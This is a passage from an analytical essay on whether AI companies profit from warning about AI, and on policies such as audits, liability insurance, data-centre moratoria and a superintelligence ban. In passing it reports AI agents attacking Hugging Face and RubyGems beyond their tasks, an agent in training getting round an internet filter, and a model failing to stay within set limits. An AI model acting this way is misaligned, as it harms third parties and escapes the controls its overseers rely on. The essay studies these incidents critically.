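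Luccioni and LaCroix choose the Hugging Face break-in as their example, but it is a poor example of talk of catastrophe crowding out talk of corporate harm. Journalists took the agents' behaviour seriously and also blamed OpenAI for missing the warning signs. Amodei's proposals in September fit the theory better, since none of them would change who owns AI or who profits from it. But he was proposing remedies for loss of control, which doesn't imply that ownership and profit are not problems too. The theory would need evidence that politicians who adopted his remedies then dropped others that they would have pursued.

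Coxon's resignation makes such evidence easier to gather, because no legislature had planned for it. Researchers could count the hours that American state legislatures spent on AI at work, data centres and surveillance before and after September 2026, and compare them with the hours spent on a corporate harm unrelated to AI, such as drug prices. Suppose the hours on AI's corporate harms fell from 40 to 30. If the hours on drug prices also fell by a quarter, from 80 to 60, the elections would probably explain both declines. If the hours on drug prices stayed at 80, alarm about extinction would be a plausible reason for the decline in the others. If the hours on AI's corporate harms instead rose to 50, the alarm would seem to have increased attention to them. Debate about extinction could also reduce the time spent on drug prices, so the researchers would need to include some legislatures that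 never debated it.

The same researchers could test for displaced worry more strictly than with a rating scale. They could show people weeks of real coverage, then ask them to divide 100 hours of a legislature's time among several dangers. They could also sort bills by the remedy each proposes. If the bills from before September mostly proposed compensation, shorter hours or limits on surveillance, and the same sponsors afterwards proposed only tests of new models, Luccioni and LaCroix would have the evidence their theory lacks.

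## Whether AI companies profit from warning about AI

Alarm about AI may benefit the companies that build it. A month after Coxon resigned, Serazio (2026) argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warning people of extinction is also a way of telling them how powerful the product is. The argument was already familiar. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote that a company selling "the fearsome power that your service promises" need not worry about scaring off customers.

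### From criti-hype to sales pitch

When Vinsel complained of *criti-hype* in 2021, he meant mostly professors, journalists and film-makers outside the industry. Techdirt gives an example from the years when people worried about social media, when critics claimed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to swing the Brexit vote and the 2016 American election. Such claims could help Facebook without its paying the critics because, as the writer Joseph Bernstein noticed, they supported its pitch to advertisers, who would love a machine that could change anyone's mind.

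The meaning of "criti-hype" has since changed. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, defines it as exaggerated *self*-criticism that promotes the power of technology. Vinsel used the term to charge critics with naivety, whereas this definition implies that a company is selling something. The newer charge needs more evidence because it is a claim about the company's gain, and often about its motive too.

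Richard Seymour's September 2026 article in Jacobin falls between the two. He does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, but he argues that their belief still helps the industry, because a technology that could destroy everyone sounds worth a huge share of society's resources. The belief also gives companies a reason to build the technology first. If careful developers hold back, careless ones will go ahead, so "the risk is the justification." Seymour points out that this fear was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015, to compete with DeepMind after Google had bought it. On this account, a company does not have to tell its employees what to say, and the sincere ones are probably the most persuasive.

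Seymour's charge of hype also depends on the warnings being exaggerated. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. In his view, researchers first use "goal" to describe what a system regularly does, then treat the goal as a cause that can produce further goals. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises how he applies this argument to the Hugging Face attack. He thinks the agents did what people had set them up to do, because engineers had given them tools and loosened their restrictions. But some of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, so his description hardly fits them.

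Seymour's other example involves no warning. OpenAI announced that thousands of its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. He objects that the company had built on the results of two mathematicians, that nobody had peer-reviewed the work, and that the institute offering a prize for the solution still considered the problem open. If he is right, the announcement was hype. But that would also mean OpenAI can advertise its models' power without frightening anybody, which makes warning of extinction an odd way to advertise.

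In *The AI Con*, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna go further than Seymour. They treat "doomers", who expect AI to destroy humanity, and "boosters", who expect it to save humanity, as believers in the same myth of AI's overwhelming power. In May 2026, an episode of their podcast, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna 2026), discussed what they called Bernie Sanders's "descent into doomerism". Sanders has nothing to gain from a higher valuation of OpenAI. If Bender and Hanna are right about him, he is engaging in criti-hype in Vinsel's original sense, because he is advertising companies he wants to restrain.

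James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities in Cork, gives a broader account in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025). He argues that executives who warn of catastrophe present themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians", a role that conveniently requires enormous investment, light regulation and decisions by a few people. He notes that since the 1950s, forecasters have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. He thinks this timeline suits the companies because it is near enough to justify spending money now and far enough away to put off accountability. He also argues that the companies' safety teams give rapid development moral cover, because ordinary regulation looks trivial next to preventing extinction.

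O'Sullivan calls all this "neither accidental nor benign", and Atal Ahmadzai, in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (2026), describes a calculated campaign. Neither cites a document or witness showing that anyone planned it. But the claim that the companies gain from these warnings doesn't depend on a plan. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, list that claim as a separate point of disagreement among people who work on AI, alongside how soon AI will do most jobs and whether a global race exists.

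### Three ways to gain

A company might gain from a warning in at least three ways, and each would leave different evidence.

| Way to gain | What we should see if it happens | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Investors pay more for companies that warn than for similar companies that don't, and companies are keen to publicise dangerous incidents | Companies that dismiss the danger raise money just as easily, and companies that warn play down their own incidents |
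| Rules that burden rivals | Companies that warn support rules that cost smaller competitors most | They fight strict rules, or support rules that exempt small firms |
| Authority over policy | Officials consult companies because they warn, and adopt what they propose | Officials reject the proposals, or listen just as much to companies that never warned |

### Investors

Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. Noah Smith, in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026), imagines a microwave oven that cooks food perfectly but also paralyses its owner and might kill everyone.

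AI differs from the products in these comparisons because an investor does not make himself safer by declining to invest. An AI that killed everyone would also kill people who had never invested in it, whereas a burning truck injures its buyer, who can avoid the danger by choosing another make.

A warning about AI could raise a company's value, as an example with invented numbers shows. An investor who sees a 2 per cent chance that a company will one day be worth $10 trillion, and otherwise expects it to be worth nothing, would value it at $200 billion. If a warning persuades him that the technology is more powerful than he thought, and he raises the chance to 3 per cent, his valuation rises to $300 billion. But the same warning may persuade a government to stop the company. If he thinks there is a one in three chance of that, his valuation falls back to $200 billion. The warning therefore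 raises the company's value only if the increase from investors' belief in the technology is larger than the decrease from their fear of government action.

Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that the politicians matter more. It points out that AI was already unpopular, that legislators were using the September warnings to call for hearings and pauses, and that OpenAI and Anthropic needed rapid growth to justify their valuations before going public. It concludes that if the warnings were marketing, they were "a massive failure".

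The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* observes that AI companies issue their warnings while raising capital at historic levels. O'Sullivan cites estimates that valued OpenAI at $500 billion in late 2025. On 29 September 2026, three weeks after Coxon resigned, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

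But OpenAI's sales had also grown enormously, and investors pay for sales. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, became the first company worth $5 trillion in October 2025, even though its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has complained for years that talk of doom does harm. So an AI company can attract investors without frightening anybody. The valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic change only every few months, so it is hard to tell whether fear raises them further. If the two companies sell shares to the public, researchers could compare their share prices with those of similar companies in the hours after each new warning.

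How AI companies handle their own accidents is better evidence of whether danger attracts investors. If it did, OpenAI should have been eager to announce every break-in by its agents, but according to The Nation, it acknowledged an attack on a German wiki only after Reuters had reported it. Outside researchers then found that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of code used by programmers worldwide, and uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages. OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible but called their actions "benign". Researchers also allege attacks on more than two dozen other sites, which the company has not confirmed.

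Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own agents after OpenAI had disclosed the first one. But a company that calls 2,000 malicious packages benign is playing down the danger rather than promoting it. Warnings about a vague danger from a future product may well help to sell shares, while a specific accident brings lawsuits and angry customers.

### Rules that burden rivals

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire the regulation that governs them and shape it for their own benefit, which economists call *regulatory capture*. One form relies on fixed costs. If a safety rule costs every developer $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue loses 0.05% of it, while a start-up with $50 million loses 20%. The large company may therefore welcome the rule despite its cost.

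AI companies can call for regulation while opposing specific rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. The next month TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous."

California's 2024 bill on AI catastrophes is a better test, because it would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have burdened OpenAI and spared most start-ups. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk, who owned a large AI company, supported it. After Governor Newsom vetoed it, Anthropic endorsed the narrower bill he signed in 2025, which places its heaviest requirements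 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

OpenAI's conduct over these bills does not fit the theory, since it opposed a rule that would not have applied to most small rivals. Anthropic's conduct fits only a little better. It supported rules that apply to itself and companies of similar size, though these could still discourage a start-up from growing that large, and they cost a company like Anthropic less if it was already doing much of what they require.

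The theory fits Anthropic's position on China better. Anthropic has long supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to Chinese companies, and Amodei makes such restrictions a condition of slowing down. They directly handicap some of his competitors. He may also be right that they make the world safer, but outsiders should want a second opinion because his company stands to benefit.

The companies' political money also goes to opposing sides. In August 2025 a group of political committees called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety bill who was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees with similar aims.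 In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that wants more safeguards. A company that profited from fear of AI would be unwise to let its president help defeat politicians who act on that fear. Brockman did roughly that, so either the fear is not very profitable or OpenAI's executives disagree about whether it is.

TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* raises the possibility that rules the biggest laboratories help design would burden smaller ones. That can happen no matter who first asked for the rules. Whether a law has this effect depends mainly on its thresholds, which are public.

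### Authority over policy

In the 2023 hearing where Altman asked for a licensing agency, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked him whether he would be qualified to run it. Altman said he loved his current job. The exchange is a fairly good example of O'Sullivan's claim that warnings make executives into indispensable intermediaries. The science writer Philip Ball makes the related complaint in Prospect that interviewers react to the industry's forecasts with amazement instead of questions.

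O'Sullivan adds that the British government's AI taskforce included people with links to effective altruism, a movement that has spent heavily on AI risk research. This shows that people worried about AI gained influence, but it is weaker evidence that AI companies did, because many of those people wanted to restrain the companies. O'Sullivan also reports that President Biden's 2023 order on AI placed its strictest requirements on the developers of the largest models, who had to share technical information with the government.

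The claim that warnings give AI companies power over policy faced a harder test in September 2026, when Amodei asked for a slower pace and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. If that claim is right, a request from the heads of four leading laboratories should have carried weight in Washington, but Donald Trump dismissed it within two days. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and mocked Amodei for pretending to be a "perfect little angel", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*.

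The companies soon regained access to political leaders. The Associated Press reported that Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. Six days later Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors with six companies. The leaders of four had endorsed a slower pace, but those of the other two, Meta and Nvidia, had not. Warning about AI may have been why Altman and Amodei were invited to the United Nations, but companies plainly did not have to issue warnings to join Trump's accord, for which their size seems to have been enough.

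### What the companies gave up in 2026

Warnings are easy to give if the person giving them never has to act on them. O'Sullivan's example is the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over his lack of candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, offered to hire them. Altman returned, and board members resigned. O'Sullivan takes this as proof that the talk of saving humanity gives way as soon as it conflicts with making money.

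In mid-September 2026, TechRadar also found that the companies had shown little restraint. None of those supporting Amodei's proposal had named a model that it would delay because of it. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models that month. Anthropic had stopped some tests of its models' hacking skills and paused the riskier kinds of *reinforcement learning*, in which developers train a model by rewarding it for results, but only for several weeks.

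OpenAI's restraint went somewhat further. Its own account, *Path to Astra*, says that after the Hugging Face break-in it paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got round a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and use of its most capable models where tools were involved, the Press Trust of India reported. On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits people had set.

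These decisions count against the view that the warnings are only a sales pitch, because a company that just wanted to sound dangerous would have issued the warnings and released the model anyway. But they were not pure sacrifices. Few businesses want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for commercial reasons alone. It also had GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime. Politicians were already investigating the company, which gave it a reason to look careful.

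Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, but cited Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Evidently, a company can delay a model without joining in the alarm. The pauses therefore show that developers found faults serious enough to act on, but not how many of those developers believe AI could cause human extinction.

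### The same suspicion on the right

Vice-President JD Vance, like some left-wing writers, suspects that the companies have something to gain. On 14 September he told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about so many leading AI companies begging the government to regulate them, and that it seemed "a bit of a Trojan horse". The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* takes him to mean that large firms hope for better terms than their competitors, which is Stigler's argument.

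Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" that pleased only China. The day before, according to a Washington Post report relayed by the Chinese news site Phoenix, he had blamed unnamed negative forces for stirring up fear of things that would never happen. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies considered the concerns overblown or self-serving. The conservative outlet The Daily Wire treated Coxon's interviews as a pitch for regulation, under a headline about the few people who win from AI hysteria.

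Seymour and Vance agree that AI companies can gain from warning about AI, but they draw opposite conclusions about regulation. Seymour thinks baseless threats distract regulators from low wages, fraud and data centres' water use, and wants attention to return to those problems. Vance is wary of regulating at all. Whether companies benefit from the warnings doesn't settle which policy is better.

People who make the accusation often have interests of their own. The New Republic notes that the administration has bet heavily on data centres, and that technology billionaires paid for much of Vice-President Vance's rise. Galbraith (2026) regards Vance's half-sceptical manner as an act that other Republicans will copy, in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*. Mint's *How Anthropic’s mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* describes Vance as alarmed on a private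 call with the heads of the biggest AI companies earlier in the year. Huang sells chips and would presumably get fewer orders in a slowdown. Nearly everyone in this dispute has an interest in it, so an interest alone is not enough to refute a speaker.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how some people can support a cause sincerely while others support it out of greed. Many places in the American South used to forbid the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers could help pay for the campaign without having to meet the Baptists.

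In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in start-ups, compared supporters of AI regulation to the Baptists and bootleggers who both backed Prohibition. His Baptists were the researchers who truly fear extinction, and his bootleggers were chief executives who would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups and free software.

Seymour gives a similar account from the left, with sincere researchers as the Baptists. But Yandle's account doesn't imply that the Baptists are wrong about alcohol, which harms the liver just as much whether or not a bootlegger profits from the Sunday law.

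A warning can be true even when a company stands to gain from it. DuPont was the largest maker of CFCs, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. It disputed the danger for years, but in 1986 it supported international limits, and it was well placed to sell the substitutes. British scientists in Antarctica, who had no commercial stake in refrigerants, had already measured the hole in the ozone layer, so the evidence of danger did not depend on DuPont.

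Yandle's account is more useful for judging remedies than for judging whether a danger is real. In the 1970s environmentalists wanted cleaner air, and coal companies in the eastern United States wanted to keep selling high-sulphur coal. Both could support a rule that made new power stations install expensive scrubbers to clean their smoke, even if they burned cleaner coal from the west. The pollution was real, but the rule suited the eastern mines and cost more than it had to. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's self-interest is a weak reason to doubt that AI is dangerous, but a much better reason to check whether the rules it favours would work as well if they were less convenient for it.

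### When to discount a warning

As with projection, a speaker's interest in a claim should lower a listener's trust when the speaker would probably make the claim even if it were false. Courts apply the same reasoning in reverse when they more readily accept a second-hand statement that could have cost the person who made it money or exposed him to prosecution, since people rarely invent such statements.

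Most warnings about AI claim both that AI will soon be extraordinarily powerful and that the company building it does not know how to control it. Any company raising money would like investors to believe the first claim, so listeners should discount it heavily when it comes from an executive. The second claim, which Hubinger admitted about Anthropic, deserves more trust because it is awkward for a company when customers, insurers or judges hear it.

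Coxon had no stock in Anthropic to protect, though Big Technology notes that people who speak out against AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. It rightly adds that these rewards do not invalidate what they say.

Financial interest is also only one reason to doubt what AI insiders say about the technology. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. That is a good reason to distrust the dates and probabilities they give, but an engineer is still better placed than any outsider to describe what a model recently did. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* adds that most insiders who expect extinction know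 very little about the fields from which they expect it to come, and an expert on language models may indeed have no idea how hard it is to make a virus.

When a financial interest makes a claim harder to trust, independent witnesses can restore some of that trust. The best witnesses are people known for arguing the opposite. Gary Marcus has spent years arguing that language models are overrated. He thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but he also calls Coxon's account of the thinking at the two companies disconcerting and plausible. The researchers who traced the RubyGems attack did not work for OpenAI and contradicted its description of what had happened. METR's investigators are less independent because OpenAI invited them in, but they still reported unflattering facts. Leigh Phillips relied on outsiders like these when he answered the charge of hype.

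These witnesses confirm that agents have attacked other companies, that developers noticed late, and that at least one developer understated the damage. None of them has seen an AI that could kill everyone, which is what Coxon and Hubinger fear. Outsiders could trace the RubyGems attack because it happened on someone else's servers. They cannot check a claim about a model that has run only on OpenAI's computers unless OpenAI gives them access.

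## Laws and institutions that would address both

Some measures meant to address both corporate power and catastrophic risk would require AI companies to let outsiders examine their models. Others would make developers pay for the damage they cause, halt their construction, or give the public half their shares. Few of these measures were in force in the United States by December 2026.

The midterm elections improved their chances a little. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, as Landes (2026) reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, and take control in January. Unfinished bills lapse when the old Congress ends, so their sponsors have to reintroduce them. Sanders plans to do so with his ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). But President Trump can veto any bill that passes, and overriding a veto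 takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### Auditors and witnesses

An audit law makes a developer open its models and records to an outside body. Amodei proposed a US federal one in November. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he wants companies to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed private bodies would test the models, and a regulator could block the release of a dangerous one. Including internal use matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and auditors who looked only at products on sale would have missed it.

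California already has a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Governor Newsom signed an order in September to speed up its implementation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Illinois legislators considered independent audits in SB 315. In Washington, the idea has reached a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* lists "independent verification organization" among the terms the draft would define in law. The accord Trump signed with six companies also promises outside auditors but is unenforceable.

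Audits work badly when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms tended to report readings just inside the legal limit. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues ran an experiment in which some factories got a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a common fund, whose readings other inspectors sometimes checked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that broke the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. An AI audit law could require all three changes, but auditors would still have no agreed way to measure whether a model would escape control.

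Audits weaken corporate power because a company no longer decides alone what the public learns about its products, but they can also strengthen it if passing an audit protects the company in court. An early version of California's SB 813, in 2025, would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. This would have encouraged developers to accept inspection, but made it harder for anyone harmed by a model that inspectors had wrongly passed to get compensation.

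Employees often know about a danger before any auditor does. Two months before the break-in, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, but thirteen current and former employees of AI companies complained in a 2024 open letter that much of what worried them was legal. California's 2025 law on catastrophic risk forbids developers of the most capable models to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public, and requires the largest developers to run an anonymous channel for such reports.

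The California protection, however, covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so someone like Coxon, who worked on pretraining, might not qualify. The law also defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, so it does not protect an employee who reports that a chatbot encouraged one teenager to kill himself. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect AI workers across the country and award dismissed employees double their lost pay. Legislators could easily write the same protection to cover people who report either kind of harm.

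### Making developers pay

Liability is meant to make caution profitable. In the two-developer example, each developer gains 2.55 by going fast, and each fast developer adds a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Suppose a court charges a developer an amount L whenever its haste causes a catastrophe. The developer expects to pay 0.05 × L, so going fast brings no net gain once L reaches 51, because 0.05 × 51 = 2.55. The court could therefore change the developer's choice by charging much less than the loss of 1,000 that falls on everyone else.

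But the catastrophe already costs the owners 20. If that is all they have in the company, the threat of a further 51 gives them no added reason to slow down. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this limit on liability the *judgment-proof problem* in 1986.

Compulsory insurance deals with the problem by making a developer pay before a catastrophe, while it still has money, since it would be worthless afterwards. An insurer that would have to pay out 100 after a catastrophe must charge a fast developer at least 5 and can charge a careful one almost nothing. The fast developer would then be paying 5 to gain 2.55.

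This works only if the insurer can tell a fast developer from a careful one, which requires the same access that auditors need. If it charges both the same premium, developers save nothing by being careful. The insurer must also have enough money to pay for the losses it covers. An insurer with only 30 to lose would need to charge only 1.5 to cover its own expected loss, and the developer would pay that and go fast. American nuclear law handles large losses by making the whole industry share them. Each power station must buy about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, every reactor owner has to contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total, so victims or taxpayers bear any further loss.

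A similar scheme for AI would make companies pay for more of the harm they do to strangers, which few of the other measures attempt directly. It might also help the largest companies, because insurers have long records for Google but none for a start-up, and may refuse to cover one. If Congress capped the companies' liability, as it did for nuclear power, the cap would amount to a subsidy.

Legislators have mostly proposed something simpler. Republican senator Marsha Blackburn's proposed *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* would require developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. A duty owed only to users might not have covered Hugging Face, which was the target of OpenAI's agents, not their user.

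Courts could also award extra damages for a small accident when it shows that a developer was running a much larger risk, as the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed. If going fast also brought a 50 per cent chance of a minor break-in, a penalty of a little over 5.1 for each break-in would make both developers careful, and owners with 20 could afford to pay it. This works only if dangerous systems cause small accidents before large ones.

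Insurance works no better than liability against extinction, because insurers know that nobody would be left to file a claim. A government has to address that danger by setting rules in advance and punishing a company that breaks them while the company still exists. The fine of 3 for going fast in the earlier example is a rule of this kind, and it made both developers careful.

### Halting data centres

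Sanders's first AI bill of 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would restrict computing power, which O'Neill and colleagues also want to cap. He announced it with the New York congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and it is recorded as S. 4214, dated 25 March (GovInfo). Companies would have to stop building and upgrading AI data centres on the day the bill became law. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites with the dense or liquid-cooled equipment that AI needs if they draw more than 20 megawatts, about as much as 16,000 American homes.

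Data centre construction could restart only after Congress passed laws requiring federal officials to approve AI products as safe before release. The laws would also have to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI and give the public a share of AI companies' wealth. Under these laws, new data centres would have to create union jobs without raising household electricity bills, harming the environment or taking subsidies, and nearby communities could refuse them.

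The bill's main effect on corporate power would therefore be to give the companies a reason to want laws they have usually opposed. Its effect on catastrophic risk is less certain. Developers would have less new computing power, but they could keep training models in existing data centres and find ways to get more out of the same chips. The bill would also forbid exporting AI chips to countries without comparable laws, so that companies could not avoid the restrictions by building abroad, but this would not stop China from using chips it makes itself.

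The two aims conflict because a halt on new data centres would benefit the companies that already own them. Existing centres would become more valuable, and a start-up would have to rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google at whatever price they asked. The long list of conditions for ending the halt is also a problem. If electricity bills were still rising, the halt could continue even after engineers had made AI safe. Or Congress could pass a weak safety law to bring back construction jobs.

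Voters have supported such limits more than Congress has. In *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, Giella (2026) reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres in the midterms, while Landes counts about 33 of 45. Landes adds that these voters were mainly worried about bills, noise and strained infrastructure, so the results are not evidence that they wanted to stop AI research.

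### Banning superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act deals with catastrophic risk most directly. Sanders and Casar announced it on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. By late November it was in committee in both chambers, as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538.

The bill's definition of superintelligence changed in the three weeks between its announcement and its introduction. Sanders and Casar's summary for the announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read strictly, that definition might have covered models already on sale. The text they introduced requires a system to beat people in most domains or tasks, as Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*. Both versions also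 include any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That test is closer to what people fear, but officials would find it hard to apply, because a developer might have to build such a system to learn that it was illegal.

The bill would also pause work on less powerful systems. It sets the threshold at 10²⁵ training operations, the same figure the European Union uses to identify models that may pose a systemic risk. Ten thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that threshold in about a month. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. An administration that disliked the pause would have a reason to staff the department quickly, but it might not choose people who would write strict rules.

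After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Officials would monitor models for dangerous abilities, such as getting round a shutdown command or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and supervise their removal. According to the summary, individual offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which would force them to dissolve and permanently stop doing business (MeriTalk, 2026).

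Dissolution avoids the judgment-proof problem because it can happen before a catastrophe. If it took 20 from the owners of a developer caught going fast, inspectors would need to catch such a developer only about 13 per cent of the time to make caution more profitable, since the expected loss (0.13 × 20 = 2.6) would slightly exceed the 2.55 gained by going fast. The difficulties are detecting violations and being willing to close a company that thousands of businesses rely on.

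The pause might protect the companies it is meant to restrain. If they could keep selling their existing models, nobody could overtake them until the pause ended. Dissolving a company would directly reduce corporate power, but the bill would give a great deal of power to one department instead. Sanders and Casar do not say in their summary whether the ban would bind the armed forces, which have their own reasons to want the kind of system it would prohibit.

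The ban would also apply only in the United States. Under the bill, the government would seek treaties and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Sanders compared this to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Unless other countries agreed, the ban would remove some of the leading competitors from the race but not end it.

### Licences and agreements to slow down

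Amodei would let companies continue, but more slowly. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build its successor, and to let a qualified agency extend it. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety work. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead, so long waiting periods depend on an agreement with China about as much as the ban does.

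Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the same day for "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. Jack Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, quotes them as saying that without shared standards, more cautious companies would be at "a competitive disadvantage". They want a limit that regulators can raise, whereas Sanders would forbid superintelligence.

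Rules of this kind can entrench the companies that ask for them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objected that under Amodei's plan, frontier developers with many lawyers would write the rules and shut everyone else out. He also complained that Amodei worries at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control the off switch.

Exempting small companies would address the first objection, and California's 2025 law largely does this with a revenue threshold. But revenue is a better measure of a company's market power than of the danger of its models. A small laboratory with rich backers could train a dangerous system before it had sold anything. A regulator could instead apply the safety rules to every model above a certain capability and use fees from large developers to pay for small developers' tests. American drug regulators similarly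 waive the fee for a small company's first application.

AI companies could agree to slow down without a new regulator, but competition law is an obstacle. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and private groups may not decide otherwise. AI companies that agreed to delay their models because racing is dangerous would be making much the same defence.

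The law allows rivals to lobby together, so OpenAI and Anthropic may jointly ask Congress for a speed limit, and following a rule that Congress imposes on everyone is not a conspiracy. Congress could also exempt agreements among the companies themselves. A well-drafted exemption would cover only safety measures such as testing and the timing of training runs, exclude prices and wages, expire after a few years, and require the companies to hold their talks in front of a regulator. Even then, the companies would be choosing the pace together, and a delay can protect their profits as well as the public, so a speed limit set by law is the better choice for someone worried mainly about corporate power.

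### Giving the public half the shares

Sanders's third proposal, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would make the public an owner through a one-off tax that companies pay in shares. He introduced it in the U.S. Senate in June 2026. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, so an investor who had owned 10 per cent of the company would own 5 per cent. The government would receive half of every class of share, including the shares with extra votes that some founders use to control their companies. Whenever a company later issued new shares, it would have to issue an equal number to the fund.

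The tax would apply to businesses with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, chips, models or advanced robots. Companies like Google and Microsoft would first have to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses within 90 days. This would stop them from using profits from search or office software to dominate AI. It could also make the new AI companies more eager for investors' money, and so more inclined to race.

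Seven commissioners would cast the fund's votes and appoint directors to each company's board. They could not own AI shares, and could not work for an AI company for five years after leaving. The bill would direct them to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. The directors they appointed could put these goals ahead of profit, and no shareholder could sue them for it. With exactly half the votes, the fund could block a dangerous plan, but it would need the support of at least one private shareholder to pass a safer one.

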